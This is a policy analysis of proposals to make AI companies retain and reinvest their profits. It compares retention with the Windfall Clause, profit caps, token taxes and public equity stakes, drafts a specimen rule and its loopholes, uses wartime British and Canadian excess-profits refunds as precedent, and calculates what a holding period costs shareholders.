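# Requiring AI companies to retain and reinvest profits: design, investment effects, firms' willingness to agree, and the pace of AI development

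## Windfall payments and the alternative of keeping profits in the firm

A retention rule is a law or agreement that requires a company to keep some or all of its profits for a period instead of paying them out to shareholders. Since the 2010s, policy researchers have debated what should happen to the money if a few artificial intelligence (AI) companies come to earn far more than any company ever has. Most published proposals would transfer the money to charities, governments or a public fund, whereas a retention rule would keep it in the company.

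Nobody appears to have published a detailed proposal for requiring AI companies to retain and reinvest their profits. By October 2026, there were detailed schemes for donating AI profits, capping them, taxing them and giving the public shares in the companies that earn them. The closest thing to a retention requirement was a passing remark in online debate that regulators should make AI companies put most of their investors' money into safety research instead of share buybacks, with no threshold, time limit or means of enforcement. The idea is therefore easiest to understand by comparison with the proposal it most resembles, the Windfall Clause, under which AI firms make a binding commitment in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits.

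### What a company can do with a profit

A company pays part of any profit in tax. It can distribute the rest, keep it as retained profit or give it away. A distribution is any payment of the company's money to its shareholders, through a dividend or share buyback. A windfall payment is a payment to the public or to charity out of extremely large AI profits.

Suppose an AI company has $100 billion left after tax. If it distributes the money, its shareholders receive $100 billion in cash. If it keeps the money, they receive no cash, but the company they own still has the $100 billion. If it donates the money, they lose it. A retention rule therefore leaves ownership unchanged but affects when shareholders can get their money and how it is used until then. This holds only if the company spends sensibly. If managers spend the $100 billion on data centres that nobody needs, shareholders lose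 as much as they would have from a donation, and others benefit less.

Retained profit is an entry in the accounts, and the company may have spent the cash on chips and buildings long before it calculates the year's profit. Fast-growing companies often choose to keep everything they earn. A retention rule makes no difference to such a company until it wants to pay a dividend.

Drafters of a rule must decide how long it lasts and what the company may do with the money in the meantime. The holding period is the time during which the company may not distribute retained profit, and the release condition is the date, event or decision that ends it. Under free reinvestment, the company may spend the money on any part of its business, including capability spending (the computing power, research and staff that make AI systems more capable). Restricted reinvestment allows only listed uses, such as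 safety research or investment outside AI. Under a blocked account, the money is kept in safe assets and the company cannot use it until release. Free reinvestment could speed up AI development, while a blocked account could slow it.

### The Windfall Clause

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that a company could promise to pay its profits to shareholders as usual up to a very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year, and to share everything above it among all of humanity. He thought the promise would cost almost nothing because any one company was so unlikely to reach the ceiling.

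Six years later O’Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, turned the suggestion into a draft policy. They define profit as income before income taxes, and they call a profit a windfall when it reaches about 1% of gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world's economies produce in a year. World output now exceeds $100 trillion, so the threshold is more than $1 trillion of profit in a single year. What a company owes then rises in steps:

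| Annual profit as a share of GWP | Share of the profit in this band that the company donates |
|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| 10% to 100% | 50% |

The rates work like income tax bands, so crossing a threshold never costs a company more than it gains. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when forecast gross world product is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% on the next $2.412 trillion ($24.12 billion), and 20% on the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The windfall payment totals $488.12 billion, a little under 10% of the profit.

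No company was close to this in 2020. Apple's 2018 profit was about 0.06% of GWP, in the band where nothing is due, and the state oil company Saudi Aramco was the only firm in the 1% band. Payments in that band are small, but they make it harder for a company to argue later that it never meant to be bound, and they give the charities that receive them some practice in handling the money.

To estimate what signing would cost today, O'Keefe and colleagues give a company a 1% chance of reaching the $5 trillion by 2060 and of owing $488.12 billion every year from then on. They discount these payments to present value at 10% a year, roughly the required return for internet software firms (the yearly return investors want for holding a company's shares). This gives a cost of $649 million in 2010 dollars, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. But their formula multiplies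 by 0.9 for each year of waiting, whereas a 10% required return calls for dividing by 1.1. Correcting this raises the cost to about $1.08 billion, which is two-thirds more than the published figure and 2.6 times the top donor's gift. That is still a small sum for a company with a real chance of making trillions.

### The incentive to innovate

Critics of the Clause worry that it weakens the incentive to invest. One early critic gave the example of a moderately risky project that returns an attractive 20% a year before tax. If corporate tax took 25% of that return and the Clause took 50%, the investor would be left with 5% a year, which hardly any company would accept.

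The critic's sum is right if the company gets no tax relief on the donation. Out of every $20, $5 goes in tax and $10 to charity, leaving $5. If the company can deduct the whole donation, it pays tax on only $10 and keeps $7.50. American law falls between these two cases because, as O'Keefe and colleagues note, a corporation can deduct donations only up to 10% of its taxable income. The figures below extend the critic's example to the Clause's other main band. They were calculated from the schedule for this report and don't come from a published source.

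| Rate on the last dollar of profit | No deduction | Deduction up to the 10% limit | Full deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Clause | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 20% (profit of 1% to 10% of GWP) | 11% | 11.5% | 12% |
| 50% (profit above 10% of GWP) | 5% | 5.5% | 7.5% |

Even if payments under the Clause are tax-deductible, the project returns only 7.5% in the top band, short of the required 10%. But the critic's example describes a company that will probably never exist. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that a firm with profits above 10% of GWP and a 20% profit margin would take in at least half of all the revenue in the world. In the 20% band, the same project still returns more than 10%. Without a deduction, the Clause would rule out weaker projects in that band, those that return between about 13% and 18% before tax. That is a loss, but a much smaller one than the drop from 20% to 5% suggests.

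This objection is weaker for spending that accounts charge against profit at once, such as researchers' wages. A company already in the 50% band that spends $100 on wages cuts its donation by $50 and its tax by $25, so it bears only $25 itself. If the spending later earns $20 a year before donation and tax, the company keeps $5, which is still a 20% return on its own money. Spending on chips and data centres reduces the donation and tax only gradually, as the equipment wears out. A company that spends heavily now and reaches the windfall bands ten years later gets no relief from the Clause, and an AI developer deciding today how much to invest is in roughly that position.

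For that developer, the main reply from O'Keefe and colleagues is that windfall profits are so improbable that they make up very little of a company's current value, so promising to give some of them away should barely change its present decisions. This reply is good for a company with a 1% chance of a windfall, but it weakens as the chance grows, and the companies with the best chance are the ones whose investment matters most. A company might also sign when the expected cost is low, then find its incentives badly weakened later, when the expected cost is high.

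They also reply that the company keeps half of each additional dollar even in the top band. AI development can harm people who have no stake in it, they argue, so a somewhat weaker incentive may not be bad, and in a world of windfall profits, sharing the gains may matter more than adding to them. In these last two replies, they accept that the Clause would weaken the incentive but dispute that this is bad. Readers who want slower AI development will see the weaker incentive as an advantage of the Clause.

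### Capital for companies that have not signed

The other objection concerns external capital, the money a company raises from lenders or new shareholders instead of earning it. If two companies are competing for the same windfall and only one has promised to give part of it away, the other will give investors a higher return. The more public-spirited company then has less to spend and is more likely to lose. Researchers have since studied this concern in formal models of an AI race. O'Keefe and colleagues accept the concern and write that the project may not be worth pursuing if bad incentives of this kind prove unavoidable.

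One tentative proposal is to let the company make its windfall payments in shares or in bonds that convert into shares. The company could then raise new money by selling preferred shares, which would rank ahead of the charities' shares in claims on the windfall.

Paying in shares instead of cash makes little difference by itself. A company that owes $1 billion in cash can raise it by selling new shares, and a company that owes $1 billion in shares can cancel the effect by spending $1 billion on buybacks. Either way, its owners are $1 billion worse off. A higher rank doesn't help much either, because rank matters when a company fails, and a failing company owes nothing under the Clause anyway. Exempting all new shares from the Clause would protect new investors properly, but the charities' part would then shrink with every round of fundraising. With 80 old shares and 10 new ones, a top rate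 of 50% falls to about 44%, and a determined company could dilute it to almost nothing.

In a better version, the company would issue the charities' shares to a trust on the day of signing, while they are cheap. A new investor who pays a fair price for new shares would then own the full return on that money, because the trust, like any other shareholder, would hold a fixed number of shares. The people who owned the company at signing would bear the cost. The drawback is that the charities would then hold an ordinary stake, which would rise and fall with the company's value, and the Clause would lose the steep schedule that made it a windfall measure.

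Retention looks attractive by comparison. Shareholders keep their claim on the whole profit, so the 20% project still earns them 15% after tax. They receive the money later, and how much value they lose by waiting depends on their required return and the length of the holding period. A company that must retain its profits also needs less external capital, at least if it can reinvest them freely. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted a clause that would not reduce a signatory's reinvestment to unacceptably low levels, and a retention rule that allows free reinvestment increases it.

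It does not answer the objection about capital, though, because investors who want their cash early will still prefer a company that is free to pay it out. A retention rule also does not serve the Clause's purpose. If AI puts millions of people out of work, money kept inside an AI company does not help them until someone taxes it or gives it away.

### Who ends up with the money, and when

A government could also cap AI profits by law, taxing away everything above a ceiling set so high that no ordinary business would expect to reach it. Supporters like the idea partly because it would deter companies that gamble on an extreme outcome. The incentive problem is worst under a cap, since a company at the ceiling gains nothing from another dollar of profit and has a strong reason to move to a country without one. O'Keefe and colleagues mention a milder variant that limits the dividends on each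 share and sends the rest to charity, much as OpenAI's capped returns for its early investors once did.

Ordinary taxes can take a share of profit with no cap, and some proposed taxes are not based on profit at all. *Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge on the use of AI models, collected at the point of sale. Governments would receive that money at once, even from a company that was losing money. The Clause need not come on top of such taxes. *The Windfall Clause* (2019), an earlier, shorter paper by O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, suggests excusing a company when its combined tax and Clause burden exceeds a reasonable limit.

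The proposals that drew the most attention in Washington in 2026 concern public stakes in AI companies. *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported in June that President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders were both interested in such stakes. In July, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Proposes 5% Equity Stake* (RTTNews, 2026), citing the Financial Times, described an early-stage idea from Altman. OpenAI would give 5% of its equity to a U.S. sovereign wealth fund, which is a state-owned investment fund, and other AI companies would do the same.

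Sanders proposed a public stake ten times as large. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate in June, would require any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI to issue enough new shares to give a public fund 50% of its equity. A seven-member commission would vote those shares and place representatives on the company's board. According to RTTNews, the bill had not advanced in Congress by July.

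| Arrangement | Who ends up with the money | When |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Charities or similar bodies get a rising share, shareholders the rest | In any year when profit passes 0.1% of GWP, with large sums only above 1% |
| Profit cap set by law | The government gets everything above the ceiling | Once profit reaches the ceiling |
| Token tax | Governments | At each sale, with or without a profit |
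| Public shareholding | A public fund gets 5% or 50% of the company, private shareholders the rest | Shares at the start, cash when the company pays dividends or the fund sells shares |
| Retention rule | Shareholders, after tax | After the holding period |

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks proposals for sharing the gains from artificial general intelligence (AI able to do nearly all human work) by how much control they give citizens over the assets that produce the income. From least control to most, they are philanthropy, cash payments from the state, sovereign wealth funds, and schemes that give people shares of their own. A retention rule would rank below philanthropy because by itself it gives citizens neither income nor control. The state would have some say, though, if the law let a public body decide on the release of retained profits or approve their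 uses.

Retention and public shareholding can be combined, and the Senate bill would give AI companies a strong reason to retain profits even without a retention rule. Whenever a company sold new shares to investors, it would have to give the fund an equal number. A project paid for with new shares would therefore have to be worth twice its cost before the existing shareholders gained anything. If the company paid for the same project out of retained profit, it would issue no shares, and the project would only have to be worth what it cost.

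The fund, however, needs the companies to distribute their profits. Newsday (2026) puts Sanders's estimate of the fund's value at around $7 trillion and the planned payout at 5% a year, or $350 billion, which would give every American more than $1,000. The U.S. Senate bill bars any payout that would require the fund to sell its shares, so dividends are the obvious source of cash. Since the fund would own half of each company, the companies would have to distribute a total of about $700 billion a year to cover the payout. If a retention rule stopped distributions, the public would own valuable shares but, like every other shareholder, would have to wait for the profits to be released.

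## Choosing the terms of a retention rule

Drafters of a retention rule have to decide which companies it covers, how to measure profit, above what threshold the rule applies, what share companies must keep and for how long, what they may spend the money on in the meantime, and who gets it at the end. No such rule exists for AI companies, but drafters can borrow from two kinds of law. During the Second World War, Britain and Canada taxed companies' excess profits and promised to refund part of the money after the war. Some countries have, or are planning, types of company whose owners can never freely withdraw the profits.

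Britain charged excess profits tax at 100% from April 1940 to the end of 1945. The tax fell on profits above a company's "standard", which was based mainly on its pre-war earnings. The Finance Act 1942 set the refund at the difference between tax at 100% and tax at 80%, so a company with £100 of excess profit paid £100 and could expect £20 back, less income tax. Canada adopted a similar scheme the same year. In the speech printed in the Canadian House of Commons' *The Budget* (1942), the finance minister, James Ilsley, proposed raising the rate from 75% to 100% and refunding 20% after the war. In both countries, only the refundable part resembles retained profit, and the government held that money rather than the company.

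### Who the rule binds

O'Keefe and colleagues' Windfall Clause defines a firm as anyone who builds or uses AI systems capable of earning windfall profits, or tries to, which could include a university or a country. A retention rule can be narrower, because only organisations with shareholders make distributions.

If a retention rule binds only the company that develops the AI, and that company belongs to a larger group, the group can make it report almost any profit. Suppose the developer has 100 left before it pays for computing power, which it rents from its parent. If the parent charges 90, the developer's profit is 10. Binding the whole group solves this, but the rule then also covers profits from advertising or phones. A drafter who wants to slow AI development should probably accept that, since the parent can use its advertising profits to buy chips for the developer.

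The rule must also keep applying to a business when its ownership changes. The UK's *Finance (No. 2) Act 1945* needed special provisions for traders who merged or swapped one business for another. To decide which losses still counted, the tax authorities had to judge whether the new business was "not substantially different in its nature" from the old one. A regulator would face the same question if a developer sold its models to one buyer and its data centres to another.

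### Which profit, and above what threshold

Accountants deduct research spending before calculating profit. A developer with revenue of 100, running costs of 40 and research spending of 60 has no profit, so under a rule based on profit it would have nothing to retain. If it cut research spending to 20, it would have a profit of 40 and would have to retain some of it. The rule therefore favours research, which at an AI developer is largely capability spending.

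The drafter could add research back, so that the same company had a profit of 60 under the rule. But the company has already spent the 60. If it had to put half of that amount into a blocked account, it would have to borrow 30 or cut its research from 60 to 30. The rule would in effect cap research. A drafter may well want such a cap, but should say so openly. The British Parliament has redefined profit for a single purpose before. The 1945 Act denied companies the income tax allowances for scientific research when they calculated their excess profits.

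Data centres cause the opposite problem. Because their cost reaches the accounts only gradually, a company's profit in the year it buys one looks much healthier than its bank balance. Suppose a company with revenue of 100 a year and running costs of 40 pays 150 for a data centre that it expects to last five years. Leaving tax aside, its accounts look like this:

| | Year 1 | Each of years 2 to 5 | Five years together |
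|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue less running costs | 60 | 60 | 300 |
| Yearly charge for the data centre | 30 | 30 | 150 |
| Accounting profit | 30 | 30 | 150 |
| Cash paid for the data centre | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| Cash flow | −90 | 60 | 150 |

In the first year the company makes a profit of 30 but is 90 short of cash, so it would have to borrow to put the 30 into a blocked account. The profit figure also depends on an estimate of how long the data centre will last. If the company expected it to last three years, the yearly depreciation charge would be 50 and the profit only 10. Wartime Britain had a similar problem with buildings and machinery that lost value unusually fast. Under the 1945 Act the tax authorities decided each allowance, and companies could appeal.

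A rule based on cash flow needs no such guess, and the company owes money only when it has some. But a company that builds another data centre every year may never have any cash left over, and it owes nothing as long as it keeps building. Canada used a similar base in 1966 for a temporary 5% levy on the "cash profits" of certain corporations and trusts. The US Internal Revenue Service's *Rev. Rul. 67-187* (1967) describes cash profits as after-tax profits with certain adjustments. The choice of adjustments can change the base substantially. If the drafter adds back the yearly charge for equipment but doesn't deduct new purchases, the company in the table has a base of 60 in a year when it is 90 short of cash.

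Payouts are the simplest base because dividends and buybacks are much easier for an outsider to see than profit. Estonia already taxes companies when they distribute profits rather than when they earn them. A payout rule works well with free reinvestment, where the only aim is to keep money in the company. It doesn't determine how much should go into a blocked account, and it has no effect on a company that pays nothing out. A drafter who wants both a limit on distributions and a blocked account will probably need to base the limit on payouts and the account deposits on some measure of profit or cash.

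The threshold is easier to set. A fixed sum linked to inflation is clearer than the wartime method, which compares a company's profit with its earlier profit. A developer that has lost money every year has no normal profit to compare with, so its first dollar of profit would count as excess. The sum should be lower than the Windfall Clause's main threshold of more than $1 trillion a year, which is too high for a rule meant to affect any existing company. The rule should apply only to profit above the threshold. With a threshold of 100 and a share of 50%, a company that earns 101 should retain 0.5. If the rule applied to the whole profit, the company could distribute only 50.5, whereas it could distribute 99 by earning 99.

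A retention rule also has to specify how past losses count. A developer that loses 50 a year for three years and then earns 100 has still lost 50 overall. Britain let companies set a shortfall in one year against excess profits in another. That seems fair to investors, but a similar allowance would delay by years the point at which an AI rule took effect.

### What share to keep

Under free reinvestment, a rule can require companies to retain a large share of profits and still change nothing. A company that earns 100 and would have distributed 30 anyway is unaffected until the required share passes 70%. A rule that puts the retained share in a blocked account can constrain a company even at 1%, because it ties up money that the company might have spent.

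Ilsley considered taking all excess profit with no refund and gave three reasons against it. Companies that gained nothing from higher profits might grow careless about costs. They also needed reserves to convert their factories to peacetime work. And because no formula for standard profits could be fair to everyone, a severe tax would lead to so many special exemptions that it might end up milder than intended. The refund he proposed was modest. At the rates in his speech, a company whose pre-war standard was $100 and that now earned $200 would pay $130 in tax, keep $70 and be owed about $17 after the war.

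The worry about carelessness is weaker for a retention rule, since shareholders still own everything the company keeps, but the worry about exemptions is at least as strong. Every company with a loan to repay or a half-built factory will ask for relief from a rule that locks up all its profit, whereas regulators can refuse most of these requests if the rule locks up only 30%.

### How long to hold it, and what releases it

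A fixed end date suits investors best, because they can calculate what the wait costs them. Canada's 1966 levy had to be repaid within a narrow window of 18 to 36 months, with 5% interest a year. The drawback is that the restriction ends on that date whether or not AI has become any safer.

The British wartime refund had no fixed repayment date. When companies wanted to know in 1942 how to show it in their accounts, the Chancellor of the Exchequer replied that Parliament would decide the conditions later, according to Hansard (1942), the official record of Parliament's debates. The following year he assured another questioner that taxpayers had a statutory right to the money (Hansard, 1943). In February 1945 an MP pressed for payment so that manufacturers could buy machine tools, and was told that Parliament had still to prescribe the date (Hansard, 1945). Repayment could begin only after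 the Act of December 1945, so a company had waited about five years for the refund on its 1940 profits. Even then the Treasury needed an advisory panel to authorise refunds, which it set up in September 1946. The panel's catalogue entry in The National Archives' *Treasury* runs to 1956.

This is a reason for caution about letting a public body decide when to release the money. The wartime companies knew that the war would end and that a legislature had promised them the money. An AI company waiting for a regulator to declare that conditions had improved couldn't be sure the declaration would ever come, and would have no such promise. The regulator would also face constant pressure from companies to release the money and from opponents to keep holding it.

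Ending the retention requirement when a company meets a safety condition gives it a reason to become safer, which a fixed end date doesn't. But the condition needs a pass-or-fail test, and the company has a lot of money at stake in the result. A test that is too easy changes nothing, and one that no company can pass keeps shareholders from ever getting their money, which amounts to confiscation. The most workable rule is probably a fixed end date that a regulator can postpone once, for a stated reason and a limited time.

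### What the company may spend it on

The table compares the three types of rule for a company that has 100 of after-tax profit, all in cash, and must retain all of it for five years. In this example, the company had already set aside 30 from other money for safety research, and the safe assets in a blocked account pay 4% a year.

| Type of rule | Extra capability spending the 100 can pay for now | What is left at release |
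|---|---|---|
| Free reinvestment | Up to 100 | Whatever the investments are then worth |
| Restricted reinvestment, safety research only | Up to 30 | Research results, probably with little resale value |
| Blocked account | 0, unless the company borrows against it | About 122 in cash |

The 30 arises because the company can pay for its existing safety research out of the retained 100 and buy chips with the 30 it had set aside for that research. The rule then adds only 70 to safety research. To add the full 100, the drafter has to require the company to spend 100 more on safety research than it otherwise would have, and nobody outside the company can be sure how much it would have spent. The drafter could use an earlier year's spending as the baseline, but companies that expect the rule have a reason to keep that year's spending low.

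Lists of permitted uses also fail when they are too broad. The Chancellor told Parliament in October 1945, according to Hansard, that companies were to use the British refunds for "the development and re-equipment of industry". The law barred them from passing the money to shareholders by any means, though he admitted that policing this "may not be altogether simple". Canada set no conditions on use and required only that a company had paid its taxes. If an AI rule copied the British wording, re-equipment would mean buying new chips, which is probably the spending the rule was meant to prevent. Permitting safety research raises a similar problem, since work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it easier to sell.

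The main questions about a blocked account are who holds the money and what interest it earns. Money held by the government is in effect a loan to the government. Ilsley counted the refundable part of Canada's personal income tax as borrowing and promised 2% interest on it. Companies got no interest on the refundable part of their tax. Low or no interest costs shareholders more the longer the money is held.

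### Who receives it at the end

The simplest rule is to let the company distribute the money, reinvest it or leave it where it is once the restriction ends. Under Britain's stricter rule, companies could not pass their refunds on to shareholders even after release. Before repayment began, the Chancellor estimated that the refunds would total about £450 million, or £250 million after income tax. These estimates imply that companies would get back about £11 of every £100 of excess profit.

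Some company forms go further and lock up assets permanently. A British community interest company, a form for businesses that serve a community, may pay only limited dividends, and when it closes, any assets left after its debts must go to another body with a similar lock. Germany's justice and finance ministries, in *Rahmenkonzept für eine Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen* (2026), proposed a stricter version, a "company with tied assets" that would have to retain all its profits permanently. Members who left would get back at most what they had put in. If the company closed, any assets left after its debts would go to another company of the same kind or to the state. The company could not remove the lock by changing its articles, and it could not use bonuses or loans that depend on profit, since these would pay profit out. Auditors from the cooperative sector would check compliance.

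Germany's proposed company form was still at the planning stage in November 2026, according to a consultant's press release, *Neue Rechtsform für Unternehmensnachfolge* (2026). In July, Green members of the German parliament had asked the government to present a bill as soon as possible. Their paper, *Neue Rechtsform „Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen“ praxistauglich gestalten und zügig einführen* (Beck, Tesfaiesus and colleagues, 2026), accepted the permanent lock but objected to the ban on profit-linked pay and finance. It argued that outside investors can share in a company's success without endangering the lock, provided they have no votes. Germany's bar association, the Deutscher Anwaltverein, raised more fundamental objections in August. Its *Bedenken und Forderungen zum Rahmenkonzept zur Einführung einer Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen* (2026) warned that the form would make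 financing harder, put capital to poor use and create a permanent guarantee.

The German form is designed largely for family businesses that can't find an heir. It would be a poor fit for AI developers, because they raise enormous sums from people who expect a share of the profits, and they pay their staff partly in shares. A permanent lock would also end the shareholders' claim on the money, and that claim is the main difference between a retention rule and a donation. The detail is worth copying, though, because the ministries considered departing members, conversion into another type of company, insolvency and audit, which a drafter focused on the holding period could easily forget.

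### A specimen rule and its faults

Nobody has proposed the following rule. It illustrates how the choices fit together when the drafter wants a blocked account, and all its figures are invented.

1. This rule applies to any company that trains AI models above a size published by the regulator, and to the whole group it belongs to. Anyone who buys the business takes on the same duties.
2. Each year the group calculates its average after-tax profit over the last three years, counting losses.
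3. If the average is above $10 billion, the group must retain half of the amount above $10 billion.
4. The group must pay that amount into an account of short-term government bonds within six months. If it lacks the cash, it may pay later with interest, but it may make no distributions until it has paid.
5. The group may not spend, lend or pledge the money in the account.
6. The group gets each payment back after five years, with the interest earned. The regulator may postpone this once, by up to two years, if independent assessors find that the group has broken a published safety requirement.
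7. After release, the group may spend or distribute the money. If the group becomes insolvent before then, the money goes to its creditors.

A group with an average profit of $30 billion would pay $10 billion into the account each year and could use the other $20 billion freely. Clause 2 is a reviewer's best starting point, because the group deducts research before it reports a profit. Leaving tax aside, it could spend another $20 billion a year on research, bring its average profit down to $10 billion and owe nothing. The rule could therefore add $20 billion a year to capability spending, although it was meant to take $10 billion away.

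Clause 4 has a similar loophole. A group that is always building data centres can always say that it lacks the cash to pay into the blocked account. The penalty is interest and a ban on distributions, but the ban doesn't affect a fast-growing company that wasn't planning any. That company can freely reinvest the money it was supposed to put in the account. A final deadline for payment would fix this, although the group might then have to sell new shares to buy government bonds, which its investors would find absurd.

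The averaging in clause 2 is fair to a company with uneven profits, but it delays the rule's effect. A group that loses $10 billion one year, breaks even the next and then earns $40 billion has an average profit of exactly $10 billion, so it owes nothing in the third year.

A reviewer should also work out the effect of clause 6 over several years. If profits stay level, the group pays in $10 billion a year for five years. From the sixth year, it gets back $10 billion for every $10 billion it pays in, so the rule takes no more net cash out of the business, though $50 billion stays locked up. After that, the rule takes out more cash only if profits keep growing. A drafter who wants a lasting restraint needs a longer holding period or a rising share, and has to accept that shareholders will wait longer.

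Clause 7 weakens clause 5. The group may not pledge the account, but lenders will see that they get the money if the group fails. They may therefore lend the group $50 billion more, which it can spend on chips. Keeping creditors away from the account would prevent this, but it would be hard to defend to unpaid suppliers while the account held $50 billion in government bonds.

The specimen also has gaps. It doesn't adjust for inflation or prevent one group from splitting into three that earn $10 billion each. It doesn't define a distribution, so a group could pass money to its owners under another name. It also doesn't specify who appoints and pays the independent assessors, and if the group does, clause 6 will rarely postpone anything.

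## Calculating what a delay costs investors

Shareholders' loss from waiting for retained profit depends on the yearly return the profit earns (g), the return investors require (r) and the number of years the firm must hold the profit (T). The method below is ordinary discounting. Nobody appears to have published it for an AI retention rule, so worked figures without a named source are new calculations.

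Suppose a company retains $1 of after-tax profit. After T years the dollar has grown to (1 + g)^T. Over the same period, an investor who requires r would expect to turn $1 into (1 + r)^T elsewhere. Dividing the first amount by the second gives the value today of $1 of retained profit:

value today = ((1 + g) / (1 + r))^T

Without the rule, shareholders could receive the whole dollar immediately, so the rule costs them as much as a tax of one minus this value.

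If investors require a 12% annual return (r) and retained money earns 4% (g), a dollar retained for ten years grows to $1.48, while the investor would have expected $3.11 elsewhere. The retained dollar is therefore worth about 48 cents today, so the delay costs as much as a 52% tax. With a five-year holding period, it is worth 69 cents, and the equivalent tax is 31%. If g equals r, the retained dollar is worth a dollar today regardless of the holding period.

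Canada's 1966 levy was much lighter. It took 5% of cash profits and repaid the money after 18 to 36 months, at 5% interest. Each dollar taken was worth between 82 and 91 cents to an investor who required a 12% return, so the delay cost about as much as a tax of 0.5% to 0.9% on cash profits.

### The three types of rule

The formula gives very different results for free reinvestment, restricted reinvestment and a blocked account because the money earns very different returns in each case. The table assumes a required return of 12%.

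| Use of the retained dollar | Value today, 5-year wait | Value today, 10-year wait | Equivalent tax, 10-year wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free reinvestment earning 12% | $1.00 | $1.00 | 0% |
| Free reinvestment earning 8% | $0.83 | $0.70 | 30% |
| Blocked account earning 4% | $0.69 | $0.48 | 52% |
| Blocked account earning nothing | $0.57 | $0.32 | 68% |
| Restricted to research that returns half its cost at release | $0.28 | $0.16 | 84% |
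| Restricted to research that returns nothing | $0 | $0 | 100% |

Under free reinvestment, the loss applies only to money that the company would otherwise have distributed. DeAngelo, DeAngelo and Skinner (2008) explain in *Corporate Payout Policy* that growing companies have more good projects than their own profits can pay for, so they do best to keep all their profits, while mature companies have cash to spare. Suppose a company earns $100 and would have distributed $30, and its next-best projects earn 8%. A rule that makes it keep everything for ten years costs shareholders about $9, all of it on the $30, because the other $70 would have stayed in the company anyway.

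Investors may even gain from the delay. Black's *Dividend Puzzle* (1976) points out that good investments can raise the shares' value by more than the dividends shareholders give up. But a company with such investments has little need for a rule requiring it to retain profits.

Restricted reinvestment can cost shareholders as much as a donation if the research has no commercial value. The cost is lower if the company was going to do some of the research anyway. In the earlier example, $30 of the $100 went to safety research that the company had already planned, so shareholders would lose at most $70.

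### Miller and Modigliani's result

In 1961 the economists Merton Miller and Franco Modigliani showed that, under certain conditions, shareholders should not care when a company pays them. In 1958 they had shown that a company's value does not depend on how it raises money, which Chicago Booth's *Why Merton Miller Remains Misunderstood* compares to a pizza staying the same size however you slice it.

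Suppose a company has $100 in cash and will receive $1,120 next year, after which it closes. Investors require a 12% return, so the later payment is worth $1,000 today and the company is worth $1,100. If it pays a dividend of $100, its owners have $100 in cash and shares worth $1,000. If it pays $200, it has to raise the extra $100 by selling new shares. The buyers will want $112 next year, which leaves $1,008 for the original owners. That is worth $900 today, so with the $200 dividend they again have $1,100.

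*MM, Coase, and Corporate Finance* (DeAngelo and Karpoff, 2026) lists the conditions. The company's investments are fixed, there are no taxes, and people can trade shares without cost. Prices reflect everything anyone knows, including what managers know. No investor or company can move market prices, and no company can offer a kind of security that investors can't get elsewhere.

Of the conditions in Miller and Modigliani's 1961 theorem, fixed investment matters most for a retention rule. A company that keeps extra cash has to put it somewhere, which changes its investments. DeAngelo and Karpoff therefore count extra retention among the choices the theorem doesn't cover. This means the theorem can't show that a retention rule would be harmless.

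DeAngelo and DeAngelo (2006) made a similar objection in *The irrelevance of the MM dividend irrelevance theorem*. They argued that the 1961 assumptions force a company to pay out all its free cash flow, the cash left over after its planned investments. If managers can keep some of that cash, payout decisions affect shareholders, who might never receive its full value. The timing of payouts is irrelevant only if shareholders eventually receive the cash's full value, including a fair return for waiting.

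Magni (2009), in *Relevance or irrelevance of retention for dividend policy irrelevance*, agrees that managers can waste retained money but thinks the emphasis on retention is misplaced. He argues that the effect on shareholders depends on whether the retained money earns the cost of capital, which for a company without debt is its shareholders' required return. Suppose the company in the example pays no dividend this year and invests the $100 at 12%. Its owners receive $1,232 next year, which is worth $1,100 today, so they lose nothing. If it invests at 4%, they receive $1,224, worth about $1,093 today. The formula gives the same $7 loss for a one-year delay.

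Magni also shows that only the retained money as a whole needs to earn the required return. If half of it earns 4% for ten years, the other half can make up the shortfall by earning about 16.8%. But a company can't count the 16.8% investment toward the shortfall if it could have made that investment without the rule.

Aivazian and Callen's *Some Fallacies in Corporate Finance* (2023) rejects DeAngelo and DeAngelo's claim that dividends matter in frictionless markets. As DeAngelo and Karpoff describe the argument, if people could make and enforce contracts at no cost, someone would take over a company that was wasting its cash and pay its owners what they were owed. DeAngelo and Karpoff reply that this is a different claim from the 1961 theorem. Either way, a takeover wouldn't release cash held under a retention rule, because the new owners would have to obey the same law.

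### Which required return to use for safe money

A serious objection to the 52% figure for the blocked account is that it applies the return investors demand for the risk of owning an AI company to money held in government bonds. This arguably mismatches cash flows and discount rates, which Damodaran warns against in one set of slides. In another, *Tying Up Loose Ends*, he says a low return is the wrong reason to mark down a company's cash, since safe investments ought to earn a low return. The right reason, he says, is that managers may do something stupid with the money, such as overpay for another company. A blocked account prevents that until the money is released.

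Suppose a shareholder's part of the account is $100. If she wants cash now, she can sell $100 of government bonds she already owns. Ten years later the account pays out $148, which is what the bonds she sold would have been worth, so the rule has cost her nothing if the release is certain.

A shareholder with no bonds to sell could borrow the $100 instead. If the loan costs 6% a year, each dollar in the account is worth 83 cents to him, equivalent to a 17% tax. At 8%, it is worth 69 cents. A large pension fund may therefore hardly notice a blocked account, while an employee whose savings are all in the company's shares may find it very expensive.

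The same reasoning applies to a company that has to invest outside AI. If it buys shares in a wide range of other companies at a fair price, it should earn a fair return for their risk, even if that is less than 12%. Investors lose out when the return is too low for the risk. Damodaran gives the example of a closed-end fund, whose investors normally get cash by selling their shares to someone else. The fund holds stocks of average risk, which should return 11.5% a year, but it earns half a percentage point less. If it paid out nothing for ten years, the formula would put its shares about 4% below the value of its holdings.

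Tax adds a smaller cost. If the company pays 25% tax on the interest in the account, a 4% return becomes 3%. A pension fund that could have earned the full 4% tax-free would then have about 9% less after ten years.

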